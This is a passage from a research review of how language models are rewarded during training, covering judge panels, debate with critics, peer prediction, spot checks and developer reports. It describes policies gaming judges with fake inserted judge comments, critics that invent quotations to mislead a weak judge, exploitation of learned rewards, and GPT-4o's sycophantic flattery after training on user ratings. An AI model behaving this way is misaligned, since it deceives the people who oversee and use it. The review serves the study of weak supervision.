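All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were also wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With one exception, statistical methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The exception was unstable, recovering more than that on one dataset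 but doing worse than a simple majority vote on another.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers and tests whether a judge can choose the better of two responses. Voting can still help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, because it protects against choosing the worst one, which was right on only 64% of the sentence pairs.

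In Zhou's school mathematics experiment, the panel failed both because the judges shared errors and because each judge was weak. If the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training, but they accepted 44%. After training, independent errors at the judges' new rates would have given 47%, close to the actual 55%. By then the panel failed mainly because training had made the policy's wrong answers more acceptable to every judge. In 255 cases, all three judges accepted a wrong answer after training when they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer, and in 117 of those cases none of them had accepted the earlier one.

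Voting can correct mistakes that only one judge makes, but it cannot make up for knowledge that most of the panel lacks, as with the five judges in Yue and Vance's experiment.

### Adding a critic

In a debate, another model looks for mistakes and the judge reads its criticism before deciding. Checking an objection may be much easier than finding it. For instance, if the critic points out the addition error in the pictures problem, the judge only needs to add three numbers.

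Kenton and colleagues used debate to train their Gemini policy on competition mathematics:

1. The policy solves a problem in private and writes a solution for the judge.
2. The same model, now prompted to act as the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and gives eight separate verdicts on the final answer.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

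Training improved the model in both roles while the judge stayed fixed. The table shows the policy's highest accuracy on new problems.

| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate but fell with the judge alone. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

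Without a critic, the policy learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic in its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy did not develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

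The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, and includes only one run with the answer key. The debate runs also used a learning rate a quarter as high, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the apparent stability could come from slower training. The judge was also not a novice, since it could solve about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at the start.

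Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, to approximate a grader that cannot solve the problems. The judge's verdicts got worse quickly without a critic and more slowly with one. Letting the solver reply to the critique, which had not helped the normal judge, brought further improvement, and accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. This is encouraging evidence that debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness, although a capable model under a word limit may differ from a model that doesn't understand the mathematics.

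In the debates in front of the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters. The policy's accuracy could still improve because training only requires wrong answers to lose more votes than correct ones. A false criticism that takes the same share of the vote from every solution doesn't change which solutions training favors.

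### Critics that win by misleading the judge

In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer critiques. This stopped the critic from dominating but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think training by debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers impose similar restrictions.

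One version of the critic's prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and to object only to errors that affected the answer. But the critic earned no reward for confirming a solution that the judge then accepted, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues believe is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, which might explain why their judge held up better. However, their results with a weakened judge were similar to those of Wells and colleagues, since the solver improved while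 the critic fooled the judge.

The judge limited what an honest critic could achieve. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct, but made slow progress when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic may therefore know that an answer is wrong and still fail to get the judge to reject it.

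Other changes worked less well than debate. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it graded one at a time. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Judging with critics that were not trained alongside the solver did no better than the judge alone.

### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training a policy. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge gave a verdict. For comparison, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

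The last column of the table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones.

| Judge | Task | Solved by the judge alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
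| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance. In the other three cases, the critic reduced the judge's FPR by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Critics helped the two judges that solved the smallest share of their problems at least as much as they helped any other judge, so a judge can benefit from a critic without being able to solve the problem. The puzzles probably make this easier than most tasks would, because a judge that could never have found the rule can still test a proposed rule on the example grids, and a critic can show it where the rule fails.

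Elasky and colleagues attribute the differences to two conditions. The critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge has to check what the critic tells it. In the two unsuccessful cases, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less when they had a critic's opinion. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. It mostly summarized the critic's opinion instead.

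The data cannot show which condition matters more, because there are only five pairs of models and both conditions fail in the same two. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal instead describe the requirement as a threshold of capability that the judge has to be above. That threshold can't simply be the share of problems a judge can solve, given how well debate worked for Gemini 3 Flash.

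A single critique produced nearly all the benefit. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged in the three successful cases. Rebuttals helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, but in that experiment the policy was also being trained on the verdicts.

A developer could check both conditions before training by comparing the critic's and the judge's verdicts on problems with known answers. This comparison would not show whether the critic stays useful once training rewards it for winning.

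### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards a participant whose answer helps to predict the other participants' answers, without requiring anyone to judge whether an answer is correct. Economists devised it for situations such as product reviews, where nobody can check the truth but honest reports tend to be related to one another.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model, here called the predictor, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after it reads another participant's answer. The score is

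score = ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

where A is the participant receiving the score.

Suppose A and B both attempt the pictures problem, whose correct answer is 41. At first, the predictor gives B a 40% chance of answering 41 and a 20% chance of answering 31. If A answers 41, the chances become 80% and 10%. If A answers 31, they become 20% and 50%. A's scores are then as follows.

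| | B answers 41 | B answers 31 |
|---|---|---|
| A answers 41 | ln(0.8 / 0.4) = +0.69 | ln(0.1 / 0.2) = −0.69 |
| A answers 31 | ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69 | ln(0.5 / 0.2) = +0.92 |

If A has worked out that the answer is 41 and shares the predictor's beliefs, it should expect B to answer 41 as well. If we treat all other possible answers as one, A's expected score is 0.35 for answering 41 and −0.49 for answering 31, so A does better by answering truthfully even though nobody has checked the answer.

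But an honest answer can be wrong, and peer prediction rewards a mistake that everyone shares. If A has made the addition error and believes the answer is 31, its expected score is 0.23 for answering 31 and −0.62 for answering 41. If both participants make the error, each scores 0.92, more than the 0.69 each would get if both were right, because 31 was the more surprising answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and predictors have the same prior beliefs, none of them can gain by being dishonest while the others are honest. They also prove that this holds approximately when prior beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and predictors. Neither result covers participants who coordinate their lies.

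The main training experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to give deceptive answers. Peer prediction was then used to choose the better and worse answers for DPO, with a predictor of only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a judge with 7 billion parameters. The predictor was far too weak to solve most of the questions, so this is a success for weak supervision. But the same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not learned to deceive. It brought back answers the deceptive model already knew how to give, and there is little sign that it taught that model anything new.

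Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores of answers from several models correlated with correctness.

| Size of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's direct score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct judging with the smallest models but worse with the larger ones. According to Qiu and colleagues, a strong predictor can guess the other participants' answers by itself, so reading one of them barely improves its predictions. All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is marked only right or wrong. But the correlation for the largest predictor is negative, so using its scores as a reward would on the whole have favored wrong answers. To choose a suitable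 predictor, a developer would need some questions with known answers.

The method also depends on who else is answering. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better. A much smaller predictor did better with two deceptive participants. In training, all the participants might be copies of one policy with the same misconceptions, which is close to the case where both answer 31.

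### Checking a few answers against the truth

Participants can also agree without doing any work. If students' marks for an essay only have to match other students' marks, they can all mark by length and never read the essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) compared peer prediction with spot checks in peer grading. In a spot check, staff grade a random share of the work, and students earn credit for agreeing with the staff on that share and a fixed credit for the rest. They proved that this simpler scheme gives stronger incentives than many kinds of peer prediction and needs fewer staff grades.

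How often staff must check students' grading depends on how much effort careful grading takes. Suppose careful grading raises a student's chance of matching the staff grade from 50% to 90%, a match is worth 10 points, and the student would give up 1 point to avoid the effort. If staff check with probability p, careful grading earns an average of p × 0.4 × 10 extra points, so it is worthwhile when p is above 25%. Spot checks can make a lazy grader careful, but they don't help a student who is already trying hard and cannot see the mistake.

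A few true labels can also correct an estimate of a policy's accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. An expert checks 100 of them and finds 50 correct, while the judge accepted 68 of the same 100. Subtracting this 18-point excess from 70% gives an estimated accuracy of 52%. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed without a judge by more than half. The proof applies to measuring accuracy, not to the number of labels a training reward needs.

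In training, small amounts of outside checking have sometimes made a large difference. Gupta and Joshi describe three studies from 2026 that added a check to rewards based on the policy's own majority answer. In one, a program translated the majority answer into a formal statement and tried to prove it in Lean. Across nine tests, three models trained with this check scored about as well on average as models trained with the answer key. One scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained with the answer key. A non-expert could run such a check, but its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it approved were wrong.

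Another study used a checker with access to tools, but only 25–39% of the answers it approved were correct. Giving the approved answers extra weight in the vote still produced better results than ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Using the same checker as a strict filter made the results worse. A checker can therefore improve a vote even when it is too unreliable to decide the reward.

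The remaining study obtained true labels for 20% of the problems. These labels prevented the collapse seen with majority rewards, but only if the researchers targeted particular problems rather than choosing them at random. This is probably because labeling problems at random leaves most of the wrong majority answers in place, so training keeps reinforcing them. Similarly, in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, accurate checks spread evenly over time prevented collapse only when they were very frequent.

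Labels for a fifth of the problems would be affordable in many fields where experts can find the answers but having them grade everything is too expensive. Labels are not available for problems no expert can solve.

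## What developers report from training and using large models

Developers' reports describe training at a scale few outside researchers can afford, and some describe failures that reached users. They are good evidence of what developers do and what can go wrong, but weaker evidence of why, because developers usually change the data, rewards and training methods together in a new model and seldom repeat the training with only one of these changed.

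### Where DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules and software tests to reward answers wherever a program could check them, because these methods resist manipulation. It used a reward model for work such as creative writing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the same policy to models that reason at length. The first, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps on mathematics, programming and logic, with rewards only from answer keys, tests and a check of the response's format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models on these tasks because it had seen models in large-scale training exploit them, and because retraining them would have taken extra computing power and complicated the process.

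For general requests, R1 learned from reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. To limit known biases, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair four times with the responses in random order, and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. Even so, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead R1 to exploit them. The paper shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

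That run is limited evidence against using a learned reward to judge reasoning. The helpfulness model was trained only on non-reasoning questions, so the policy may have lost programming skill as a side effect of training to score well on other requests. DeepSeek based its decision to avoid learned rewards for reasoning on its own experience, and the paper doesn't compare the two kinds of reward on the same reasoning problems.

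The released model apparently suffered no such damage from 400 steps. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 during the final stage. The largest gains were on tests of general responses, such as ArenaHard, where its score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. But an AI judge scores ArenaHard, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to create the reward model's training pairs. The gain therefore shows that an AI judge rated the responses higher, but people may or may not agree.

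### A verifier for proofs, and a check on its criticisms

An answer key is of little use for grading proofs in ordinary language, so DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score AI-written proofs of competition problems as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained the verifier to predict these scores without a reference solution, giving it a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

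The verifier could still earn the full reward on a bad proof by giving it a low score and inventing a mistake to justify it. Experts therefore graded the verifier's criticisms as well, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade reduced the reward for invented mistakes.

On proofs kept out of training, the meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. However, the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise could come from criticisms that the meta-verifier overrates.

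The policy's task was to write a proof and then assess it. Leaving aside a check of the format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the policy's mark for its own proof agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts the policy's reasons. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the policy gets no reward for marking it perfect but up to 0.24 for also giving it 0. Without such training, a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

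As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labelling them took experts longer. Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier examines a proof several times.
2. When it reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or drop out.

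In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced the experts' labels. The paper reports that the replacement labels agreed well with expert judgment but gives no figure.

Repeated checking catches flaws that the verifier sometimes detects, but not flaws it never detects. If it detects a flaw one time in five, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is less than one in a million. A proof with a flaw the verifier never detects gets a 1, and the next verifier trains on that label.

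The final results suggest that such blind spots did not ruin the training. Mathematicians graded the best proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. Because people made the final assessment, these results are better evidence of sound reasoning than a high score from the verifier would be. But they come from an extensive search for the best proof, and the paper doesn't give the verifier's false positive rate, so it is unclear how often training rewarded a flawed proof.

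### Judges for everything else

Newer models use judges for a much wider range of work. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the earlier reward models, which output only a number, with a judge that uses a rubric to reason about a response. The model being trained is also the judge, and training improves both its responses and its judging. The report says this produces "highly robust scoring" and needs few human annotations, but its account of the method includes no error rate or comparison to support the claim.

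When one network both writes and grades responses, a rising reward could mean better responses or a more lenient judge. Zhou separated these possibilities by having the untrained model grade answers from before and after training, and a developer could do the same. The finished DeepSeek-V4 models are weak evidence of how well the judge worked, because they combine what more than ten specialist models learned.

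*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model trained with verifiable rewards and a rubric reward, for which the model critiques its own responses and compares them in pairs. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents its successor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the judge for Kimi K3 is an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They add that neither report states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and that the Kimi K2 team leaves finer handling of calibrated uncertainty to future work. Agnihotri and Kapoor are promoting their own calibrated judge, but the omission matters for judging how far to trust these rewards.

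A tournament also picks a winner when every candidate is wrong. If the ranking serves directly as the reward, training makes that wrong answer more likely. With an answer key, a group of wrong answers earns equal rewards and produces no update.

### Gains and failures at Gnani.AI

The Indian company Gnani.AI gives a more candid account in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 32-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. The team trained the released version with verifiable rewards and an unreleased experimental version against a judge. The table shows how the experimental version's scores changed, in points on each test's own scale.

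| Task | Change after training with the judge |
|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | +5.8 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Translation (FLORES) | −17 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | −24 to −38 |

The four gains were measured with answer keys or test programs, so the policy did give more correct answers. Some of the improvement may come from finishing more often, since empty and unfinished responses also became rarer. The judge's contribution is uncertain without a comparison run trained on random rewards.

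The largest losses came mostly from how the answers were phrased. The policy still found the answers in passages about as often, but it put them in sentences, and the test penalizes extra words. If the right answer has two words and the response is a 12-word sentence containing both, the F1 score drops from 1 to 0.29. The loss in translation was more serious. In translation into English, the share of responses in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the source text.

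The team's first attempts to control the length of the policy's reasoning failed even more clearly. The judge saw only the final response, so the length of the reasoning drifted during training. When Raj and colleagues added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score went up. When they instead rewarded a target length, reasoning shrank by 60% and AIME scores fell by more than 25 points. The team finally penalized only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

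Mixing in verifiable rewards didn't help either. The team intended to grade 70% of the training problems with the judge and 30% with an exact check. But the software discarded groups in which all 16 attempts had the same reward, which removed 35–49% of the groups graded by exact check. It discarded none of the judge's groups, because the judge had to rank one response above another, so the judge's share of the remaining groups rose to about 80%.

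The judge had scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a fixed test, compared with 87.3 for a judge about nine times its size. However, it was trained on preferences labelled by an AI model, and the team never compared its verdicts with human preferences in Indian languages.

Training the policy to imitate an earlier version of itself recovered 81% of the lost performance and kept most of the gains. The earlier model's word-by-word probabilities restored behaviors that the judge had not rewarded, such as giving short answers. The repair also caused some losses, including 4.8 points on school mathematics in Indian languages.

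Verifiable rewards can be accurate about what they check, but they caused similar trouble in the released version. They did not require an answer in the language of the question, and the share of English answers on one test of Indian languages rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, but putting the final answer in the required box more often alone reproduced 94% of that gain, so most of it may not reflect better mathematics.

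### When users' approval became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began rolling back the update because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI (2025) explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable responses, as Sharma and colleagues had found with paid annotators' preferences.

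Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The user trial was unlikely to expose sycophancy because it relied on user approval, as the new reward did, so a policy that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

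Users can give a thumbs-up to an incorrect answer, so this case is only indirect evidence about rewards for reasoning. The update also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. OpenAI published no comparison with a version that left out the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

### Models' opinions of their own work

Models also misjudge ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

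The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Controlled tests suggest that much apparent self-preference comes from mistakes a judge would accept from any author, and that could be true here. Either way, a developer who used such a model to grade this kind of work could reward the worse version.

Opinions mattered much less for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Reading the proof's 17 million lines at one line per second would take nearly 200 days without a break, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent computer checks.

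Five days after the release, a version with only 76,000 lines appeared. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with further computer checks. None of these checks required a grader who could have found the proof. A program can't check in the same way whether a model has picked out the key findings of a study, which the models struggled to do in Epoch AI's tests, because that task has no formal statement.
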